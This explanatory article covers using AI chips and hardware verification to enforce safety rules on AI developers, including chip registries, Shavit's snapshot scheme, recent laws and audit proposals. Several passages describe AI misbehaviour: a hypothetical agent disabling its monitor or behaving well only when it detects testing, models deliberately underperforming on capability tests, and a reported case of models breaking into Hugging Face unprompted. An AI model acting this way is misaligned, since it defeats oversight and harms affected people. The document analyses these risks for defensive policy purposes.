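# Using AI chips to enforce minimum safety and security standards on all AI developers

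## Why would a regulator look at chips to enforce safety rules on AI developers?

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware that runs it. Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which sit in large data centres and use as much electricity as a town. A regulator who wants every large developer to meet the same safety and security standards could trace these chips through their manufacturers, buyers and power bills to find out who holds them. The regulator could then check what the holders do with the chips and act against those who break the rules.

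A regulator would look at chips mostly because the alternatives are harder to control. Training data, code and finished models are all files, which are easy to copy.

### Training runs, chips and FLOP

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. At the start, the weights do nothing useful. In a training run, which lasts weeks or months, chips repeatedly run examples through the network, measure the error in its output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference.

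Computation is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. AI chips are data-centre processors that do huge numbers of these operations in parallel. The best known are NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so developers spread the weights over many chips. They connect the chips with fast links because the chips must exchange results after every adjustment to the weights. A group of chips working as one system is called a cluster.

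According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), AI supercomputers with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but by 2024 the developer xAI had one with 200,000. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

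Developers spend this way because more compute tends to produce better models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reviews the "scaling laws", the finding that a model's basic measures of performance improve smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. Compute is therefore a rough guide to how capable a general-purpose model will be. However, scaling laws are poor at predicting when a particular ability will appear, and some specialised models perform impressively with far less compute.

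### What makes compute governable

A regulator might look at the chips used for training because training is the last stage at which what it has to regulate is still large and in one place. Most industries face rules on the product, and Sastry and colleagues expect rules on released models too, but they give two reasons why those would fall short for the most severe risks. First, one copy of a model needs little compute to run, so once the weights are public or stolen, nobody can reliably find all the copies. Second, the harm need not be proportional to the scale of use. A model could do severe damage by designing a dangerous virus for one user, or cause trouble inside the company that built it before any customer sees it.

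Of the inputs to training, compute is the easiest to get hold of, and Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make it so.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable. A big cluster fills an industrial building, needs cooling plant and draws tens of megawatts, and its owner must obtain permits and a grid connection. Outsiders can already find many of them. By September 2026, *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group with no legal powers, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Sastry and colleagues add that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Working out what the chips are doing is harder than finding the building, since its exterior doesn't show which model they are training, or whether they are training one at all.

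Compute is also excludable, meaning that someone can withhold it. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and a chip that one customer is using is unavailable to others. Algorithms and datasets are not excludable once published, because taking down the original leaves the copies available. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s, for example, and failed.

Compute can also be counted, unlike the talent of a research team. Chips have known speeds, so a regulator can calculate the most work they could have done from the number of chips and the length of time.

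Finally, few firms make the chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs. Chip design has since become less concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's own TPUs are equivalent to almost 4 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, and Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as the main source of AI computing power in China. Ownership, however, has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator with accurate records from these five American companies would know where most of the world's AI chips are.

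Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed chip-based rules could expose private data, leak trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever controls the chips. They disagree among themselves about which policies are desirable, but they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. They also treat compute as a proxy. Regulators can use a FLOP count to decide which training runs deserve scrutiny, but someone still has to examine the model.

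### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. That is the speed which Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses for the H100, a data-centre GPU. Chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume the run gets 40% of their theoretical output:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

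The cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP per day (86,400 seconds). It takes about 29 days to pass 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, and about 289 days to pass 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force.

Ten thousand chips is no longer a large cluster. In May 2026 the largest single site, Meta's Prometheus, had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 has since passed it. Here is the same calculation for larger clusters, with a Grok 4-sized training run added.

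| H100-equivalent chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 145 days |
| 760,000 | 9 hours | 4 days | 19 days |

A developer with 10,000 chips cannot match the largest known training run in any useful time, so a regulator interested only in runs of that size can ignore that developer. A developer with an entire top-tier site could finish a run that large in under three weeks. A regulator relying on quarterly reports would find out only after the model had been trained.

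This calculation is approximate. The 40% is an assumption, and a cautious regulator would use 100%, which cuts the first figure from 29 days to under 12. Numerical precision also affects the result. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so two developers can honestly report different totals for comparable training.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Proposals in this area tend to conflate monitoring, verification and enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by which of these they do. Monitoring detects what compute is doing, for instance from a cloud company's billing records. Verification proves that a claim about compliance is true. Enforcement prevents or punishes a breach. A power meter can monitor compute but can't verify compliance, because a climate simulation can draw as much current as a training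 run. A regulator that has proved a breach still needs the means to stop the run or fine the company.

Ansari compares the EU's AI Act, the US executive order (revoked in January 2025) and the voluntary British system of testing models before release, and finds that all three rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has set up an independent technical check on whether the figures are accurate, or on whether developers have disclosed every run that counts. A company that wants to avoid the duties that apply above 10^25 FLOP can report a number just below that threshold, and the regulator has no technical means of its own to check it.

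The obvious remedy is to compare what a developer reports with what it could have computed, an idea that predates all of these laws.

### From countable chips to a proposal

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), 59 researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks asked how outsiders could check what AI developers say about themselves. They worried about a race in which each company cuts corners because it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Most of their suggestions concerned audits and software. But in an appendix on arms control, in a discussion they labelled exploratory, they called hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle", because chips perform a finite number of operations per second and are made of materials that inspectors can count and track.

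Elsewhere in the same work, Brundage and colleagues suggested that an auditor might notice that an organisation has more computing power than it reported using on a project, and so uncover undisclosed activity. This check would work less well at today's scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's usage at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with its compute over that year split roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development. Much of the research share goes to experiments that never become a product. An auditor would therefore find a large gap between available compute and declared training at any leading developer, even an honest one, and would need some way to learn what the remaining compute was used for.

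Shavit, then at Harvard University, supplied the first detailed design for using chips to enforce rules on AI developers. AI chips would keep occasional traces of the weights in their memory, which inspectors could later match against the developer's own record of the run. This widens what a rule could cover compared with 2020. If inspectors can establish what a run did, a rule can cover its total compute, whether the training data contained code for cyberattacks, or how the finished model scores on a test of dangerous abilities. Shavit acknowledges that owners already had hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that the scheme does nothing about small training runs or weights that have already leaked. He lists open technical problems that, if solved, would make the system work.

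Also in 2023, Avital Balwit, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, turned these ideas into a plan for regulators in the magazine Asterisk. The plan's central requirement is that anyone using large numbers of advanced chips would have to prove that the models they train meet certain safety and security standards. Three mechanisms would support this requirement.

The first is a registry of chips. Fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make these chips, and the makers already mark each one with a number that is hard to remove. A public agency could therefore record every owner, resale and scrapped chip, much as states do with cars.

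The next step is preregistration. Before a large run, the developer would declare what it intends to train, what safety measures it has in place, how its previous model did on its tests, and which tests the new one will face. The data centre could file its own declaration as a cross-check. This would be useful because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and the data centre's owner has its own records and less reason to distort them. To confirm that a run matched its declaration, Balwit points to Shavit's method. Until that is ready, a regulator could settle for compulsory reports of large runs and identity checks on customers, like those that banks carry out.

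The last step is enforcement, through fines, criminal penalties, confiscation of chips or an order to halt the run. Balwit wants it to work within weeks or months. Based on the table above, even weeks may be too slow for the largest sites, which makes the declaration before the run more important.

Balwit argues that the plan would spare academics and start-ups. At the $10,000 to $40,000 a chip quoted in 2023, the chips alone for the 10,000-chip cluster in the example would cost $100 million to $400 million, which few start-ups have. A registry can enforce bad standards as efficiently as good ones, and Balwit admits that the content of the standards is the weaker part of the plan. Nobody knew how to train a model that would consistently refuse to do harm, and tests for dangerous abilities were at an early stage.

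### The chain of claims

The case for going through the chips comes down to four claims, each of which leans on the one before:

1. An outsider can verify what a large training run did, even when the developer would prefer to hide it.
2. Regulators can therefore enforce rules on such runs, in time to matter.
3. They can therefore hold all developers to a common minimum, including the ones abroad and the ones that would rather not take part.
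4. Everyone is then safer, because no developer can gain an edge by skipping precautions.

The early literature focuses mostly on the first claim, which is an engineering question. The third depends at least as much on politics as on engineering, since a chip registry binds only the countries that join it. For the fourth, Shavit briefly argues that competitors who would all prefer to test more carefully don't because they fear that someone will secretly undercut them, and that a rule everyone can check removes this fear. This argument holds only if the rule's precautions actually reduce harm and the developers outside the rule are too small to matter.

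## What would the minimum rules require, and which of them can be checked by machine?

Large AI developers already have legal duties in the European Union and California, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. All three laws use a compute threshold to determine which developers they cover. Most of their requirements, such as risk assessments, safety plans, good security, and prompt accident reports, leave no direct trace on a chip. A regulator who wants to enforce these duties through hardware first has to work out which ones can be checked using facts that a machine can record.

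### The duties that already exist

The EU's AI Act sets two tiers of duties for general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The company that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm across the EU market or to public health, safety or society. The company then has heavier duties.

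The 10^25 threshold was still in the version of the law dated 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission must change the threshold when technical progress outdates it, and can also designate a model below it whose abilities match those of the most capable models.

*Article 55* contains the heavier duties. A developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and give both the model and the machines that hold it an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The article doesn't set a passing score for the tests or define "adequate". Developers can follow an approved code of practice or try to convince the Commission that their own methods are good enough.

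A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The developer can argue in the same notice that the model is weaker than its FLOP count suggests. If the Commission agrees, the heavier duties no longer apply.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, that is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 17 times the systemic-risk threshold. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could use a powerful unreleased model extensively before these duties apply.

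*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. A developer risks the same fine for supplying misleading information or refusing evaluators access to a model. But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so it will mostly be reading what developers send it.

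California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who have used more than 10^26 FLOP on a model, including later fine-tuning, but its main duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company making $500 million, compared with up to 3% in the EU.

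New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, under the terms the governor and legislature agreed on when it was signed in December 2025. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

None of these laws specifies how safe a model has to be, which in California is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a dilemma in which rules that come too early may lock in measures that don't work, and rules that come too late leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies choose their own precautions, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it, in the hope that better rules can follow once there is more evidence. New York and Illinois have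 since adopted similar frameworks.

### What Amodei would add

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies these laws bind, wants federal law to go much further. He opposes a pause, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace.

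Under the rules described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model (one near the limit of current ability) or start using one internally. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control dangers. Embedded evaluators would get "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

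That last power goes well beyond the Californian law. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for using it, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That process could easily take longer than a three-week training run, so the power would depend on something like Balwit's preregistration.

The limit on self-improvement could be a waiting period during which a much stronger new model may not help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do such research. It also postponed the training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). These steps are voluntary, and Amodei argues that voluntary steps can't be enough because a single company that defects can endanger everyone, which is also the argument for a common minimum. His company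 would gain if its rivals had to match its costs, although this doesn't make the argument wrong.

The plan is unlikely to become law soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it was poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

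### Security: five levels of attacker

Any common minimum should include security, because the developer's legal duties don't pass to a thief who copies the model's weights. The EU requires "adequate" protection, and California requires large developers to describe their security measures. Neither specifies which kinds of attackers the protection must stop.

The usual way to fill this gap comes from RAND, a US research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company at each level could probably keep out. In the rough version below, each level adds to the measures of the one before.

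| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Roughly what it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, days, $1,000 | Basic passwords, updates and access rules |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, $10,000 | Good commercial practice: encryption, strong logins, prompt patching |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a disloyal employee | Ten experts, months, $1 million | Weights on a few closely watched systems, very few people with access, checks on insiders |
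| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Weights cut off from ordinary company networks, strict limits on data going out |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | Near-total isolation, guarded sites, hardware with a supply chain that the company has checked |

A legislator could write "level 3 for every developer above 10^26 FLOP", and everyone would know what threat it referred to. The levels are still judgements, because nobody can test a company's defences by running a billion-dollar state operation against it. Nevo and colleagues thought that the top level would take years of further work and help from national security agencies, so a law that demanded it immediately would amount to a ban.

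Parts of each level are simple to measure, such as the flow of data. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. If the only cable out of the training cluster can carry one gigabyte a day, a thief needs about 1,000 days to copy the file out, and a meter on the cable can confirm the limit. This works less well for chips that serve customers. A company that answers a billion requests a day with two kilobytes of text each already sends out two terabytes daily, so a thief could hide the file in half a day's traffic. In that case the regulator has to find out who can access the weights and whether the company would notice a theft, which probably requires sending people.

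### From a duty to a testable fact

Here, a rule is machine-checkable if a program with accurate records can determine whether it has been met without human judgment. For example, a program can check whether the model with a particular fingerprint scored 12 on version 3 of a particular test, but not whether the model is safe.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one weight gives a different hash, and finding two files with the same hash is practically impossible. To check that a developer ran a required test, a trusted machine computes the hash of the weights, runs the test on them, and signs a record containing the hash, the version of the test and the score. Later, the regulator has a trusted machine compute the hash of the model customers are using. If the two hashes match, customers are using the model that was tested.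 Nobody outside the company sees the weights during either step.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report for the British public research funder ARIA, examines how far this approach could go. It assumes that AI chips carry a guarantee processor, a second processor sealed in with the chip that observes its work and applies agreed rules. The chapter on safety norms begins with the problem that "safety" is a vague word and states disagree about parts of it, such as bias and misinformation. Better hardware can't solve this, so Aarne and Petrie consider only loss of control, where a powerful general-purpose AI acts in ways that people can no longer correct. More governments agree that this should be avoided.

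Even this narrower idea is too vague for a chip to enforce. Aarne and Petrie argue that a safety norm must be technically precise before hardware can enforce it automatically, or verify it without exposing the developer's secrets. A human inspector can judge messy evidence but has to see it, and it may include the model itself. A chip can keep the evidence private only if it can do the whole assessment alone, which requires an exact condition to test. Aarne and Petrie offer three candidates for such a condition.

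One rule would require every developer to use at least a set amount of compute to supervise each model it deploys, for instance with other AI systems. Compute is easy to count, so this is the most precise of the candidates, but a developer could meet it by running a monitor too weak to notice anything. Aarne and Petrie would leave the choice of monitor to the developer, and say only that a minimum could help stop rivals from undercutting each other on safety spending. That seems right if most developers want to supervise their models properly and are deterred only by the cost, but a minimum would do much less about a developer who doesn't care about supervision.

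Aarne and Petrie also suggest requiring a model to pass a test for deception and manipulation. Nobody has a general test that a chip could run unattended and that a clever model or developer could not fool. They hope one may be possible, perhaps with help from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. In the meantime, they would accept tests in which outsiders question the model and see how it behaves, but not how it works. These tests would be less automated and less private.

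The last candidate requirement is proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers and surviving there unaided. A high score on a test shows that the model has the ability, but a low score only suggests that it doesn't, because the testers may have given it poor tools or instructions, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

Hardware is better at checking plain facts about a training run. Aarne and Petrie list the compute used, the amount of data, the number of weights, which tests were run and when, whether particular kinds of data were present, and how much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) came afterwards. A developer could prove that a run stayed within the agreed limits without revealing the numbers. If chips with guarantee processors were scarce, regulators could use them only to test the finished model, which takes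 far fewer chips but doesn't show how the developer made it.

The table sorts the main requirements on this basis. A "yes" assumes that the records are honest and complete.

| Requirement | Checkable by machine? | What a record could establish | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare compute above a threshold | Yes | Total FLOP | Which runs count towards one model |
| Run a named test on named weights | Yes | Hash, test version, score | Whether the test measures the right thing |
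| Keep a listed dataset out of training | Yes | That no listed file was among the data | Whether a reworded copy got in |
| Keep weights inside a protected boundary | Yes | Which devices held the weights | Whether the boundary is strong enough |
| Keep out a dangerous kind of data | Partly | A filter's verdict on each document | Where to draw the line, and how many misses to accept |
| Spend a minimum on supervision | Partly | Compute spent | Whether the supervision works |
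| Wait before a new model helps to build the next | Partly | When and where the weights ran | Whether the work was AI research |
| Reach a RAND security level | Partly | Encryption, software versions, access logs | Staff vetting, physical security, response to a break-in |
| Report serious incidents | Partly | Logs that support or contradict a report | Whether something went wrong, and how badly |
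| Assess risks before training | No | That a document existed on a given date | Whether the assessment is sound |
| Block or allow a model | No | Test results, as evidence | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| Release only safe models | No | Test results, as evidence | Whether the model is safe |

The two rows about data show how a small change of wording can move a rule from one group to another. A program can compare every training file with a list of forbidden hashes, but a French translation of a forbidden document has a different hash. A rule against "detailed instructions for making a pathogen more contagious" would cover the translation, but a program can only apply it through a filter that estimates what each document is about. If the raw data contains 10,000 such documents and the filter catches 99% of them, 100 get through, and someone has to decide whether that is too many.

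Incident reports depend first on somebody noticing the incident and speaking up. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, on their own initiative, broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A chip does much the same arithmetic whether it is producing the text of a cyberattack or a recipe, so records of compute alone would not have revealed the break-in. Such records could still help after an incident is reported. Aarne and Petrie point out that a developer who reports that its model tried to cheat its tests may look as if it wants to scare rivals into slowing down, and a record that outsiders can verify would make the warning easier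 to believe.

California's law states developers' duties loosely because nobody yet knows which precautions are best, but a chip can only apply an exact rule. If regulators write exact rules too early, chips will enforce the wrong ones. The sensible compromise is probably to use hardware to establish facts, such as how much compute a developer used, which tests it ran and on which weights, and to let regulators revise the standard those facts must meet. Chips would then not automatically enforce most of what people mean by safety.

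### How a model can pass every test and still be unsafe

Suppose a law requires one test for AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks on their own. The test has 1,000 office tasks, and in each one the agent has a chance to switch off the software that monitors it. A developer runs all 1,000 tasks, and the agent never switches off the monitor. The chips then sign an accurate record of the hash of the model's weights, the version of the test, and the score of zero failures.

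If the agent switches off the monitor with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of a perfect score on 1,000 tasks is (1 − p)^1000. This stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.3%, so a perfect score is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure about every 330 tasks. If customers give the agent 100,000 tasks a day, that could mean 300 failures a day. A longer test would help, and a regulator could require one.

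A longer test won't help if the agent can tell that it is being tested. Training rewards a model for doing well on graded tasks, so the agent may have learned to behave when it sees signs of grading, such as tidy folders and invented company names, and to take shortcuts otherwise. It would then pass a million such tasks. The calculation above would not apply, because it assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the agent's real work.

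The developer then connects the agent to a client's payment system, which the test did not include. The weights haven't changed, so the hash still matches the signed record. The regulator can confirm that the model on sale is the one that passed, and nobody has broken the law. To find the danger, somebody would have to compare the test with the actual use, look for signs that the agent behaves differently when it detects that it is being watched, and ask the developer's engineers what worries them.

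### What auditors would add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine whole companies, not only their models. It warns against judging a company by one part alone, because risk comes from the combination of software, computing hardware and the way people make decisions, as with the agent in the payment system. Auditors would interview staff and see model internals, training processes, governance records and how the company allocates compute. They would also choose their own tests, because the company might prefer ones it expects to pass.

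Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the starting point for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to soon reach the second level, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's claims. The top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

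Companies usually pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and other ways of paying auditors. Audit findings can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The proposed remedy is for each finding to list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one stops being true. A machine could check some of these conditions, such as whether the model's weights still have the same hash.

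An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Documents that the company wrote and logs that it could have edited aren't enough to reach that level. Records from the chips might supply some of the missing evidence, as long as the company can't forge them too.

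## How can an inspector check that a declared training run followed the rules?

In Shavit's design, the chips supply evidence that the developer can't easily forge. While a model is training, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer must later supply a full account of the run that explains every fingerprint. The inspector can use this account to find out how much compute and what data went into the model, provided it is true. Repeating a small part of the run should expose a false account.

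Shavit considered a developer that would break the rules only if it could still appear to follow them. A developer that openly refuses inspection shows that it isn't complying.

### What the chips record

Each chip in a cluster holds only a piece of the model's weights. At random times, firmware (the chip's built-in software) would briefly pause the chip, copy its piece of the weights to the developer's storage, and compute a hash of the copy. The chip would keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or send it to a server that the inspector trusts. The inspector can't work out the weights from the hash, but can use it to check that the developer hasn't later substituted a different copy.

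Snapshots have to happen at random times, because a developer who knew when the next one was due could load harmless weights just before it. They also have to be rare, because one paused chip can hold up the thousands working with it. Shavit's calculations use one snapshot per chip every ten days on average.

None of this works if the owner can replace the firmware, so chips would have to run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and manufacturers would sign only versions that take snapshots. Shavit expects that an owner with unlimited physical access could still defeat these protections. Inspectors would therefore examine a sample of chips by hand, because most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide.

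A bigger gap is that the same chips can do work other than AI training, such as climate modeling, and there is no simple way for the firmware to distinguish the two. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from taking snapshots, and the inspector could vouch only for the rest. The exempt chips could be enough for a large training run. If a developer with 1.7 million H100s, roughly what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, exempted a tenth of them, it could complete a run the size of Grok 4's on those chips in about 85 days. The inspector would need some other way to watch the exempt chips, such as power meters.

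### How many chips to inspect

A random sample of chips is enough, which matters because inspecting every chip would be impractical. Suppose 1% of a developer's chips hold evidence of a run that broke the rules. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of holding no evidence, so the chance that 300 independent choices all miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspector therefore finds at least one incriminating chip about 95% of the time. As long as the share is 1%, 300 samples work as well for a million chips as for 10,000.

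Shavit's formula calculates that share from the size of the run. Suppose the inspector wants to catch a run of H FLOP that lasts T days. The developer owns C chips, each capable of a FLOP per day. The run then occupies at least H / (a × T) chips, which is a fraction H / (a × T × C) of the stock. Each chip takes f snapshots a day on average, at random times, so the chance that it has taken at least one in the M days between inspections is 1 − e^(−f × M). Multiplying the two gives q, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence:

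q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

To catch the run with probability p, the inspector must examine s chips in each inspection period:

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) × M / T

The last factor matters because a long run spans several inspections, and each is another chance to catch it. With a snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, 95% of the chips in a run would hold evidence. The table gives Shavit's results for a 90% chance of catching a year-long run on H100s. A dash means the owner has too few chips to finish the run in a year.

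| Size of run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips owned | 100,000 chips owned | 10 million chips owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3, 2020) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 | – | – | 58 |

Large training runs are easy to detect because they use so many chips. Small runs are nearly impossible to find in a large stock of chips, which is another reason to exempt them from the rules.

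A snapshot from before a run crossed the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped training there. Shavit therefore promises only to catch runs that reach twice the limit, and a regulator who wants to catch them earlier must use a smaller H in the formula. For the developer with 1.7 million H100s, catching a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP means setting H at 2.5 × 10^26, which requires about 520 inspections a year. One or two inspectors could do this if each can handle 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumes.

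Slow detection is a bigger problem than staffing. Monthly inspections might not catch a run that broke the rules until 30 days after it ends, when the developer already has the weights and can copy them.

Shavit also checks whether a developer could avoid detection by spreading the work differently. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because each chip faces more rounds of inspection, while using more chips for less time raises the chance. A developer has a better chance of hiding a run by pooling chips from several owners, since each owner's share may be too small to notice. Inspectors can counter this by sampling chips worldwide as if one owner held them all. For runs of 10^25 FLOP and a stock of 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that this would take 232,000 inspections a year and 232 inspectors. The International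 Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. For runs of 10^26 FLOP, the same formula gives about 23 inspectors.

These figures hold only if the inspector draws from a complete list of chips. If a developer trains its model on 50,000 chips that aren't on the list, the inspector won't find the run, however many listed chips they sample. Shavit proposes starting the list at the factories by monitoring production lines, then tracking each wafer through cutting and packaging to the final buyer. If chips went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Each inspection also checks the chosen chip's serial number to confirm that the owner hasn't resold it.

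### Repeating part of the run

Once an inspector has a fingerprint, the developer has to explain where it came from. To do this, the developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the code and settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints (complete copies of the weights, saved at intervals). Even one chip's piece of the weights contains millions of numbers, so a different training run is very unlikely to produce the same piece.

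The inspector can test the transcript by repeating segments of the run, since repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original. Shavit's approach builds on proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let developers prove they had trained a model themselves. The inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the first, runs the recorded data through the recorded code, and compares the result with the second. Each segment can be repeated on its own because the first checkpoint contains everything the earlier training contributed. That checkpoint must include the optimiser's state, the running averages that many training programs use to decide how far to move each weight.

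This recomputation gives a result close to the second checkpoint, but rarely identical to it. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add up thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips or software versions may group them differently. Each training step starts from the rounded result of the last, so the results of two repetitions gradually diverge even if nobody cheated.

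*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying deep-learning training, notes that two runs following the same procedure from different random starting weights end with different but equally valid models, so there is no single correct result to compare with. So it, too, spot-checks segments against checkpoints that the trainer has committed to, and accepts any result within a set tolerance.

That tolerance is hard to choose. If it is too tight, honest developers fail. When each honest segment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, an inspector who checks 300 segments has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. If the tolerance is too loose, a developer can hide small changes. Shavit counts a transcript as fake only if it differs substantially from the real one, so a developer that left out a few forbidden documents might well pass. Recomputation is therefore better suited to checking the total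 compute or the general make-up of the data than to enforcing a ban on particular files.

The compute and storage needed for this check depend on how often the developer saves checkpoints. With 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes 3% of the original compute and would probably reveal a transcript in which 1% of the segments are false. With 100,000 segments, repeating 300 takes only 0.3% of the compute, but the developer has to store ten times as many checkpoints. At 10 terabytes each, which is plausible for a model with a trillion weights, the checkpoints would take up 1,000 petabytes. In both cases, the inspector would almost certainly miss a single false segment.

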